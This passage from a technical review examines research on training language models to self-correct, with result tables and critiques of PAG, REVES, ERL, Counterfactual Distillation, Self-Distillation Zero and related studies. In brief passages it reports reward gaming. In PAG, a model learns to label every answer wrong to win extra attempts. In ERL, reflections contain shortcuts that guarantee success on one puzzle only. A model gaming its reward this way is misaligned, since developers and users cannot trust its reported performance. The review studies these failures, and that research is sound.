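| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

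PAG came first in all three columns, but the methods' scores were close. Its final scores beat the first answers of the model trained on single attempts by 3.6 to 4.3 points, which is similar to SCoRe's 2.6-point gain in the original paper. Plain reinforcement learning did as well as SCoRe on the two smaller tests, even though the Qwen model changed fewer answers as training went on. This collapse therefore harms accuracy less than the original paper implies.

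The verdicts help to prevent collapse. When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues made the model revise every answer regardless of its verdict, it soon stopped making changes. But in one experiment, the reward for each verdict included part of the reward for the next attempt, and the model learned to call every answer wrong because this always gave it another attempt. Rewarding verdicts only for accuracy solved the problem, much as SCoRe's separate rewards remove the incentive for deliberate mistakes.

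Finding errors was easier to teach than fixing them. On MATH500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers and 91.2% of its right ones. It therefore revised wrong answers on about 25% of all problems and right answers on another 5.5%. Accuracy rose by only 3.0 percentage points, so the model must have fixed between an eighth and a third of the errors it found, depending on how many right answers it made wrong.

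PAG also did better than independent sampling when both produced the same number of solutions. Voting among eight solutions after one round of self-correction beat voting among independent solutions with four times the sampling budget. This comparison counts solutions but not written verdicts, so it is harder to judge how much computation PAG saves.

### Turning near misses into new prompts

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning and changes the prompts instead. Before each pass through the training problems, the current model gets up to eight attempts at each one. REVES keeps the traces that start with a wrong answer and end with a right one, then splits them into exercises. In some, the model revises an answer from the trace, and in others it judges whether an answer is correct. The model trains on these exercises together with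 the original problems.

This way, a wrong answer appears only in the prompt, and training never reinforces it. Liu and colleagues point out that some forms of multi-attempt reinforcement learning give a whole trace one score, so if two wrong answers precede a right one, they are rewarded too. They also found that generating the exercises once, at the start, worked much less well than renewing them before every pass, because the model stopped making its old mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had found the same distribution shift in imitation.

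The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. In the middle column, the model stops at its first right answer, as identified by an oracle label. In the last column, a rule based on the model's confidence determines when to stop and which answer to keep.

| Training | One attempt | Up to four, with oracle label | Up to four, with own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 76.1% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
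| Plain multi-attempt reinforcement learning | 75.9% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| PAG | 76.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| REVES | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

REVES has a large lead with the oracle label but comes last without it. Part of the reason may be the revision prompt, which tells the model that its previous answer is incorrect. This is always true with an oracle label, but if the same prompt follows every answer, it is false whenever the model was already right, which is most of the time on MATH500. REVES did better on the harder AIME 2025 problems, where most first answers are wrong. Stopping by confidence raised its score there from 9.3% to 15.1%, compared with a rise from 10.4% to 12.5% for the model trained on single attempts.

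As with Reflexion on FEVER, the oracle results don't show whether a model corrected its answer or just tried a different one. Liu and colleagues give an example of this in their proof that equally good first answers can lead to different results after several attempts. They compare two hypothetical models on a question with N equally likely answers. One model always gives the same answer, and the other guesses afresh each time. Both are right with probability 1/N on one attempt. After K attempts with an oracle label, the first is still at 1/N, while the second has reached 1 − (1 − 1/N)^K. With four possible answers and four attempts, that is 25% against 68%, although neither model has corrected anything.

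Programming is a fairer test, because developers can run public test cases without knowing the solution. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. In the middle column, the model reads the test results and revises its program up to 32 times. In the last column, it writes independent programs and a scorer picks one, presumably with the same budget.

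| Training | One attempt | Successive revisions | Independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 18.0% | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| Plain multi-attempt reinforcement learning | 19.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| PAG | 19.5% | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| REVES | 18.9% | 29.5% | 29.3% |

Liu and colleagues highlight REVES's 6.5-point lead over the model trained on single attempts when both revise. But that model does much better when it writes independent programs, and REVES leads its best score by only 1.7 points. PAG scores higher than both when it writes independent programs. REVES's main benefit here is that revising works about as well as starting again, whereas for the other three models revising was three to five points worse. REVES got the highest score of all, 31.0%, with a search method that mixes new programs with revisions.

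When a program can score every attempt precisely, repeated revision can go much further. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model directly on one geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The model matched the best published result, 2.635983, which earlier systems had reached with larger models.

### Training without an answer key

All these methods need an answer key or test cases during training, even if the model later works without them. A mathematical proof usually has neither, and its argument can be invalid even when its conclusion is right. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this by training a language model to verify proofs. Because the verifier can report faults that don't exist, a further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the reported faults are real.

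*DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards the model that writes the proofs for finding and fixing problems in its own work before it submits a final version. As the proofs improve, they become harder to judge, so DeepSeek uses more computation to verify them and trains a better verifier on the resulting labels, without further human labelling. The paper reports strong results in competition mathematics. However, an error that the verifier misses every time could pass into the labels used to train the next one.

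## When training on reflective reasoning raises accuracy, is it because the model corrects itself?

Most of the methods in the previous section have the model write a separate second answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead review their work within one long text. They often reach an answer partway through their written working, then check it before giving the final answer. On the remainder problem above, for example, a model might get 3, write "Wait, let me check", redo the multiplication and get 3 again.

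Fine-tuning on reflective reasoning can make a model more accurate. Research from 2025 suggests that most of the gain comes from the model being right more often the first time it states an answer, rather than from learning to catch its mistakes.

### How often re-checking changes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line of the working that gave a possible final answer, called a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these candidates and agreed with about 94%. The paper counts the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

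Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. Mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. According to the paper, re-checking took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The token counts in its appendix imply a range of about 15% to 41%.)

The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the five problem sets. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The true share of wrong answers fixed is higher if re-checking also made some right answers wrong.

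| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Tokens spent re-checking | Fix rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |

Re-checking looks more useful by these fix rates than by the 2% figure, because most first answers were right and most reflections had nothing to correct. The models also re-checked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers on MATH500 but 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

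On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% on first answers to 97.4% on final answers, so it fixed at least two thirds of its wrong first answers. Some of these fixes may not be real, because if the marking model wrongly marked an intermediate result as an answer, the correct answer that followed would look like a correction. A marking error rate of 6% could account for much of the 5-point gain.

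Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Allowing up to three candidates on problems that seemed likely to need them reduced the loss from 3.8 points to 2.9 and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Re-checking therefore improves accuracy somewhat, but it uses many tokens.

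### Training on more re-checking

To find out what reflections contribute to training, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six datasets with different amounts of re-checking, cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer in one dataset, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then wrote a final answer from the cutoff. Each dataset contained 28 million tokens, so the dataset with one candidate per solution covered 6,754 questions, while the one with six covered only 3,405.

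They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. With solutions by Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates beat training on one by 4.05 points, averaged over the two models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and re-checking for 0.3. The models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution to gain that 0.3. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and re-checking for 1.15.

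All the training solutions ended in correct answers, including those cut off after the first candidate answer. The later re-checks must therefore have mostly confirmed answers that were already correct, and a model can't learn much about correcting mistakes from solutions that contain hardly any mistakes.

Kang and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment. For about 6,000 problems, they had two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one with at least one successful correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They mixed the two kinds in different proportions and measured the fix rate per re-check, which is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

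| Training solutions with a correction | Llama fix rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% |

Training on more examples of correction did not raise the fix rate. Kumar and colleagues had also found that imitation taught little self-correction. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) suggests this is because imitation raises the probability of the whole text without separating a good decision to try again from a good new solution. Distribution shift may also have contributed, since the models trained on Qwen3-8B's mistakes rather than their own. A solution needed only one correction to qualify, so even the 100% dataset may have contained many more confirmations than corrections.

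### Why would first answers improve?

Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with more reflections expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem, which helps it with new ones. They call this "one possible explanation" and didn't test it. A test would compare reflections that take a new approach with reflections that repeat the old one.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It examined what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after their first answers and found that it mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones. If the reflections in Kang and colleagues' data were similar, the models trained on that data saw less variety than the explanation requires.

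Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the middle of each reasoning text, where they often found detours and repeated checks. The table shows average accuracy on two maths tests and one science test after training on different parts of these texts.

| Model and training data | Full text | Beginning only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|
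| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K | 73.5% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |

Dropping the middle of the text did no harm and may have helped a little, so the detours there don't seem to be why this training works. But this tests Kang and colleagues' idea only indirectly, because Hwang and colleagues kept the end of the text, where most re-checking of a finished answer would be. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse without the end, which fits the finding that later candidates are useful in training.

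### Does reinforcement learning do the same?

Kang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using only imitation. To study reinforcement learning, they compared two published maths models with their versions from before that training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the gain from re-checking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

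The accuracy formula from the first section helps explain this. Each extra point of first-answer accuracy adds 1 − *b* − *f* points to the final score, or 0.83 points if the break rate *b* is 2% and the fix rate *f* is 15%. So as long as re-checking fixes few mistakes, rewarding the final answer mostly rewards getting the first answer right.

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) derives the same expression and points out that the better a model is at correcting itself, the less it gains from being right at first. In experiments with questions about videos, reinforcement learning on final answers turned re-checking from harmful to helpful, while first-answer accuracy stayed flat. The pattern in the two maths models therefore does not hold for all reinforcement learning. SCoRe's programming results are another exception, because the whole gain came from the second attempt.

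### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' measure of correction misses mistakes that a model fixes before it states a first answer. If a model multiplies two numbers wrongly, notices two lines later, and fixes the mistake before stating any answer, they would count its first answer as right. Improvements in first answers may therefore include some self-correction. The trained models used about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer whichever dataset they had learned from, so they probably didn't do much more checking along the way, though they could have checked better.

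Models can correct errors partway through a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued from the altered text, with the error presented as its own.

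In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered solution multiplied by 1.5 and got $15. When Llama 3.3 70B continued the solution, it wrote that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2 and corrected the overtime rate to $12.

The next table shows the share of problems solved with and without an inserted error.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error |
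|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, while the smallest models usually carried on with the error. Two large models without special reasoning training also recovered fairly often, so reasoning training probably strengthens an ability that models already have. QwQ's recovery depended on whose text it was continuing. On GSM8K, it solved 66.4% of the problems when it had written the opening itself, but 24.0% when another model had.

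Silver and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. Anyone who rereads the answer can see an overtime rate that contradicts the question, but a model's own mistakes often come from a misunderstanding that rereading won't fix.

Studies of unprompted changes of strategy are less encouraging. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for such changes in over a million solutions, most of them by small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o found them in about 6.3% of solutions, and they did not become more common as training went on. In maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of the solutions with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without one.

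Part of that gap arises because models change strategy more often on some problems than on others. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy is harmful, since a model is more likely to change strategy when its solution is already going badly. Their criteria also require a new strategy, so many corrections of simple slips, like the one to Eliza's pay, might not count.

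The timing of a revision seems to matter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to AIME problems. Early, isolated repairs often occurred in correct solutions, while wrong solutions more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late in the text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models correct themselves more than other models, but self-correction isn't among the behaviours most closely associated with right answers.

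Prompting a model to reconsider can work better than waiting for it to do so on its own. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider its maths answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a few rounds of forced reflection sometimes raised a model's success rate on a problem from under 5% to nearly 100%, and sometimes lowered it.

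### Errors in a model's own text

Why would a model need prompting to fix a mistake it is able to fix? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it depends on who seems to have made the mistake. The same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own response) / (share corrected in the user's message).

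The blind spot rate is 0% if a model corrects an error in its own response as often as the same error in a user's message, and 100% if it never corrects the error in its own response. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's response.

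| Source of the errors | In the user's message | In the model's response | In the response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions with wrong answers | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions with inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with errors a language model really made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models were capable of correcting most of these errors, and a single word was often enough to prompt them to do it. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

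Tsui traces the difference to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical text contains no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median text contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. These texts are much longer, which exaggerates the contrast, but Tsui also tested the explanation with an experiment. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning texts, over 98% of them not about maths, reduced the blind spot by 76%.

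On the GSM8K errors, this training raised the share that Llama corrected in its own response from 1.9% to 36.3%. It also lowered the share that Llama corrected in the user's message from 65.2% to 55.6%. That drop accounts for some of the reduction in the blind spot, but most of the reduction comes from better self-correction.

Tsui compared a model trained on long reasoning with plenty of re-checking to one without such training. Kang and colleagues' models had all had such training, and only the share of successful corrections in that training varied. This difference could explain why their results seem to conflict with Tsui's, since their models' fix rate didn't change. Both results make sense if a modest amount of reflective text teaches a model to re-check its work, which is enough to fix obvious errors, and further examples don't make it better at fixing difficult ones.

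Tsui's results on natural errors support this reading. Tsui took six sets of mistakes that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A blind spot for their own text can't explain the remaining errors, because the models failed to correct those even when they were presented as the user's. Some were probably beyond the models' ability.

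### The look of reflection

Models may learn to recheck their work without becoming more accurate. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After training on only 8,000 solutions, the Qwen models reflected in about 75% of their responses, up from under 5%, but accuracy fell in every model family tested. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma 3 1B lost about three quarters of its score.

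Reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than others in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. Luo and colleagues argue that longer responses give a small model more chances to make mistakes. They tested this on arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Models at this stage often wrote "wait" and restated the equations, but kept making similar mistakes.

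With more data, accuracy recovered and responses became shorter. Qwen2.5-14B passed its original score after training on 16,000 solutions and reached 66% after 32,000. The smallest models did not fully recover even with 220,000 solutions. Qwen2.5-0.5B finished at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B at 15%, down from 24%.

The amount of data may not be the only cause. Luo and colleagues used 8 solutions per weight update for the smallest dataset and 128 for the largest ones, with the same learning rate. Updates based on fewer examples are noisier, which could have damaged the models trained on little data.

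The early damage also persisted during reinforcement learning. Small Qwen models that had first trained on 8,000 long solutions stayed less accurate throughout than models that went straight to reinforcement learning. Models that had first trained on 128,000 improved faster and ended up much more accurate than those that skipped this training. This was true even of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which had started reinforcement learning with a lower score than the version not trained on long solutions.

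## Can lessons from reflection be trained into the weights?

A developer can train the lessons of a Reflexion-style agent into the model's weights so that they no longer depend on the prompt. The model fails, reflects and tries again, and the developer then trains it to give the improved attempt directly from the original prompt, without the reflection. The target is x → y₁, as in Constitutional AI's supervised stage, except that task success takes the place of a written principle.

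Some lessons are poorly suited to training into the weights. Training on the second attempt in the mug example would teach a model to go straight to desk 1 for the lamp in rooms it hasn't searched, which helps only if lamps are usually there. A habit that works in every room, such as reading each description to the end, could carry over to new tasks. The gain from training should therefore depend on how well the lessons apply to tasks other than the one that produced them.

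### Corrected attempts as extra training data

In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version of this with agents built on open models. The agent attempts each training task three times, and its successful attempts go into the training data. Each failed attempt goes to a separate model, the reflector, along with feedback such as test results. The reflector writes one revised attempt, which is added to the training data if it succeeds.

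The reflector starts from the same base model as the agent, so the improvement doesn't come from a stronger teacher. Dou and colleagues first trained the reflector on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, and on its own corrections that had worked.

| Agent and task | Prompting only | Trained on its own successes | Corrected attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, HotpotQA | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
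| Llama 2 7B, ALFWorld | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |

The agent achieved these scores without the reflector. Attempts have to be marked as successes or failures only during training, when a developer can reasonably have an answer key. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on successes. Training on the corrected attempts as well added ten right answers on 500 HotpotQA questions and about 19 completed tasks out of 134 in ALFWorld. The corrected attempts came on top of the agent's own three, so it's unclear from these scores alone whether a reflector finds new successes more efficiently than giving the agent more tries would.

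### Reinforcing attempts and reflections together

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* uses one model for everything and combines the loop with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and gets a reward r₀ and feedback f₀ in words. If the reward is below 1, it writes a reflection s and tries again:

y₀ ~ π(· | x)

s ~ π(· | x, y₀, f₀, r₀, m)

y₁ ~ π(· | x, s).

Here "~" means "sampled from", and m is a memory of reflections that led to success on earlier tasks. Unlike Reflexion, this method (ERL) keeps its memory from task to task. (As written, the algorithm stores a reflection only if the second attempt earns more than 1, which is the maximum reward. Presumably a reward of 1 is enough.)

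Training then does two things. Reinforcement learning minimises the average of

−A log π(y | context),

where y is a first attempt, a reflection or a second attempt, and the context is whatever the model had read when it wrote y. The advantage A comes from the rewards and is positive for outputs that did better than usual. A reflection has no reward of its own, so it gets the reward of the attempt that follows it. The distillation step minimises

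−1[r₁ > 0] log π(y₁ | x),

where 1[r₁ > 0] equals 1 if the second attempt earned any reward and 0 otherwise. This is the step that removes the reflection.

The tests used two games and a version of HotpotQA with a search tool. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. Both games appear as grids of letters, and the agent has eight moves. Nobody tells it what the letters mean or how the game works. It earns a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. HotpotQA also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

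The baseline is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each task and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. The table shows the average reward on new tasks, which the trained model attempts without a reflection.

| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
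| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

ERL beat GRPO in all six cases with roughly equal compute. GRPO had ten attempts per task, while ERL had five first attempts and up to five second attempts according to the main text, or four of each according to the appendix. The reflections took extra compute, but ERL was also ahead when the paper plotted reward against training time.

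The large gain on Sokoban has a fairly simple explanation. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, and a model that nearly always fails produces almost none. For the two games, ERL's reflection prompt has the model write a "Master Rulebook" that covers what the symbols mean, what each action does and which strategies work. These lessons hold for every puzzle in the game, so they are ideal for training into the weights, but a developer could also have written them into the prompt. The experiments don't show how much of ERL's lead would remain if both methods had started with the rules. On HotpotQA, where no such rules are hidden, the gains were 11 points for Qwen and 3 for Olmo.

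The last column of the table shows scores for a version without written reflection, in which the model reads only the full record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better. Scores fell in every case, but Qwen still reached 0.59 on Sokoban, keeping about two thirds of its gain over GRPO. On FrozenLake, this version did much worse than plain GRPO. Retrying can therefore raise or lower scores, and written reflections seem to make it more reliable. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since each game had only 100 test puzzles.

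Removing memory mattered less. Qwen's score fell eight points on FrozenLake and did not change on the other two tasks, and Olmo did slightly better on Sokoban without memory. The paper suggests that a weak model may store mistaken reflections early and then keep reusing them.

All of these versions include the distillation step, so it isn't clear how much distillation contributes. Reinforcement learning on second attempts could improve first attempts by itself, as it did for Kumar and colleagues.

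At first, the model reflected on successful attempts as well as failed ones. Its reflections sometimes contained shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but were useless on others, and training became unstable. Reflecting only after failures helped with this. It also kept more of the training data on-policy, because it led to fewer second attempts, which the model might seldom have written without the reflection.

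### Training on single decisions

In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the reflection should be removed from the training prompt, using a method that trains on one changed decision at a time.

Ge and colleagues' agent reviews its attempt every few steps and again if it fails. It picks the step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The program resets the environment, replays the agent's actions up to that step, and lets it decide again with the lesson in its prompt. Training then minimises −log π(a′ | h), where h is the original history up to that step, without the lesson, and a′ is the new action. To preserve what the model can already do, they also train it on a fifth of its successful attempts.

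Like Reflexion, this method works only where a program can reset the environment. It also needs a success signal to choose which attempts to rehearse. It doesn't seem to filter the changed decisions by success, because the pseudocode stores all of them, whether or not the new branch succeeds. Some may therefore be no better than the originals.

Ge and colleagues compared two versions of the method, both starting from a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with GRPO. Both versions used the same changed decisions, but one kept the lesson in the training prompt and the other removed it. Neither model was given lessons during testing.

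| Training | WebShop, one attempt | WebShop, any of 128 | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, any of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 67.3% | 85.4% | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Changed decisions, lesson kept | 65.9% | 84.8% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Changed decisions, lesson removed | 66.4% | 89.2% | 65.3% | 78.4% |

Removing the lesson gave better results in all four columns. This makes sense, because a model that always trains with a lesson provided learns to follow lessons, and it won't have any when it is used.

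The table's columns headed "any of 128" give the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in 128 independent attempts. Ge and colleagues compared the method with GRPO in ten combinations of model and benchmark. The method solved more tasks within 128 attempts in all ten, but did better on a single attempt in only five. So the model learned to solve more kinds of task some of the time, without becoming reliably better at first attempts. This would help developers who can check many answers or who plan more reinforcement learning, but users who get one answer would hardly notice it.

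Part of even this gain came from the rehearsal. On ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulator, three models trained only on successful attempts did nearly as well as those also trained on the changed decisions. Adding the changed decisions led to three to seven more solved tasks out of 150 when the models had 128 attempts at each task, and made almost no difference when they had one.

These comparisons weren't matched for compute, because the method adds about three hours to the 6 to 20 hours of GRPO the model has already had. When Ge and colleagues continued GRPO instead, single-attempt success rose to 71.2% on WebShop and 70.7% on Sokoban, higher than any result in the table.

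Their stronger result comes from alternating the two methods, which reached 74.3% and 78.7%. They say this used the same training budget as the longer GRPO run. Here first attempts did improve, by 3.1 and 8.0 points over GRPO alone. The alternating version also trains the model to write the reflections that led to success, so the changed decisions may not explain the whole gain.

### Using the reviser as a teacher

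ERL and *Counterfactual Distillation* both assume that the model can already revise usefully once it knows it has failed. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distillation Zero* that this isn't always true. Qwen3-4B scored 59.6% on AIME 2024, and only 60.7% when it was told whether each answer was right and then revised. They therefore first trained the model to revise, then distilled its revisions.

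In the first phase, the model answers 10,000 maths or programming questions. A program checks each answer and adds a fixed phrase. After a wrong answer, the phrase is "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right one, it is "Let me rephrase the above solution." The model writes three revisions, and He and colleagues keep about 6,000 traces that end in a right answer. With p for the phrase, the training minimises

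−[log π(y₁ | x, y₀, p) + log π(y₀, p, y₁ | x)].

The first term trains the model to revise. The second trains it to produce the whole trace from the question alone, including any wrong first answers. This training lengthened the model's answers on AIME 2024 from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500, and the model often wrote that its work was wrong and started again.

The second phase turns this into shorter answers. The model, now the student, answers a new question once. A frozen copy from the end of the first phase acts as the teacher. It reads the question, the student's whole answer and the phrase that says whether it was right. For every position in that answer, the teacher then gives its probabilities for the next word-piece, as though it were writing the answer again with this knowledge. The student learns to match them by minimising

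Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y, p, y₍<t₎)),

where y is the student's answer. A single right-or-wrong verdict thus becomes a correction at every word-piece. For wrong answers, the corrections were concentrated on a small share of the text. In one geometry problem, they fell on a faulty argument from symmetry.

The table shows average accuracy on eight maths and programming benchmarks. All the models answer once and get no feedback.

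| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Imitation of its own correct answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| First phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first phase, but that phase also made answers much longer, which amounts to the model revising as it answers. The second phase brought the length on AIME 2024 back down to about 3,500 tokens and still raised accuracy there from 66.7% to 68.3%. Before either phase, Qwen3-4B had scored 59.6% with slightly longer answers. This is good evidence that practice at revising can improve a model's first answers, because the improvement remained after the extra text was gone.

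By itself, the second phase raised the original Qwen model's average accuracy only to 51.4%, presumably because that model revised too poorly to teach well. When He and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher with the newly trained model, which revised better, and continued training, accuracy on one of the maths sets rose by at least another 3 points.

He et al. matched the sampling budgets of their two-phase method and GRPO. Their method generated 49,000 answers, or about 225 million tokens, and GRPO generated 60,000, or about 222 million. GRPO made only one pass through the questions, and they acknowledge that more passes might improve its results. Doubling its budget by sampling eight answers per question instead of four raised its average on the maths benchmarks from 51.7% to 52.3%, well below the two-phase method's 57.3%. With both models, GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, the one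 whose questions came from the same source as the maths training data.

A smaller experiment compares training on revisions with training on first answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of problems in Countdown, a game much like the Game of 24. The table shows its accuracy after training to imitate different texts.

| Training texts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Its own first answers, correct ones only | 55.2% |
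| Its own revisions, unfiltered | 52.9% |
| Its own revisions, correct ones only | 63.0% |
| Answers from a copy trained with GRPO, unfiltered | about 88% |

When both sets were filtered for correctness, revisions were better training targets than first answers by almost eight points. Kutasov and colleagues also found rewritten answers better than first ones, but they had no answer key to filter with. Here, unfiltered revisions were worse targets than filtered first answers. Reinforcement learning had taken the copy to about 91% (last row), so revision was a poor substitute for it on this task.

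He et al. tested only models that answer briefly. They expect trouble with models that reason at length, because a false start in a long text may be useful exploration rather than an error. When they tried a related distillation method on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on during training, the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 63.7%.

### Training on the explanation alone

All these methods train the model on better actions or answers. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, leave those out and train only on the reflection. Their agent attempts a software task, and the same model then explains what happened. The prompt asks for a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. With s for this explanation and f for the available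 feedback, training minimises

−log π(s | x, y₀, f).

Explanations of both failures and successes count, and the model doesn't need to succeed on a second attempt or even make one. On later tasks, the model receives no stored explanation and writes no new one.

In one example, the agent had to fix a clash between two uses of the name "session". It renamed the parameter in one function but overlooked the same clash in another, and the tests failed. The lesson in the explanation was to check related functions when an internal name could collide with one chosen by a user. Unlike the location of a lamp, this lesson could help with other programs.

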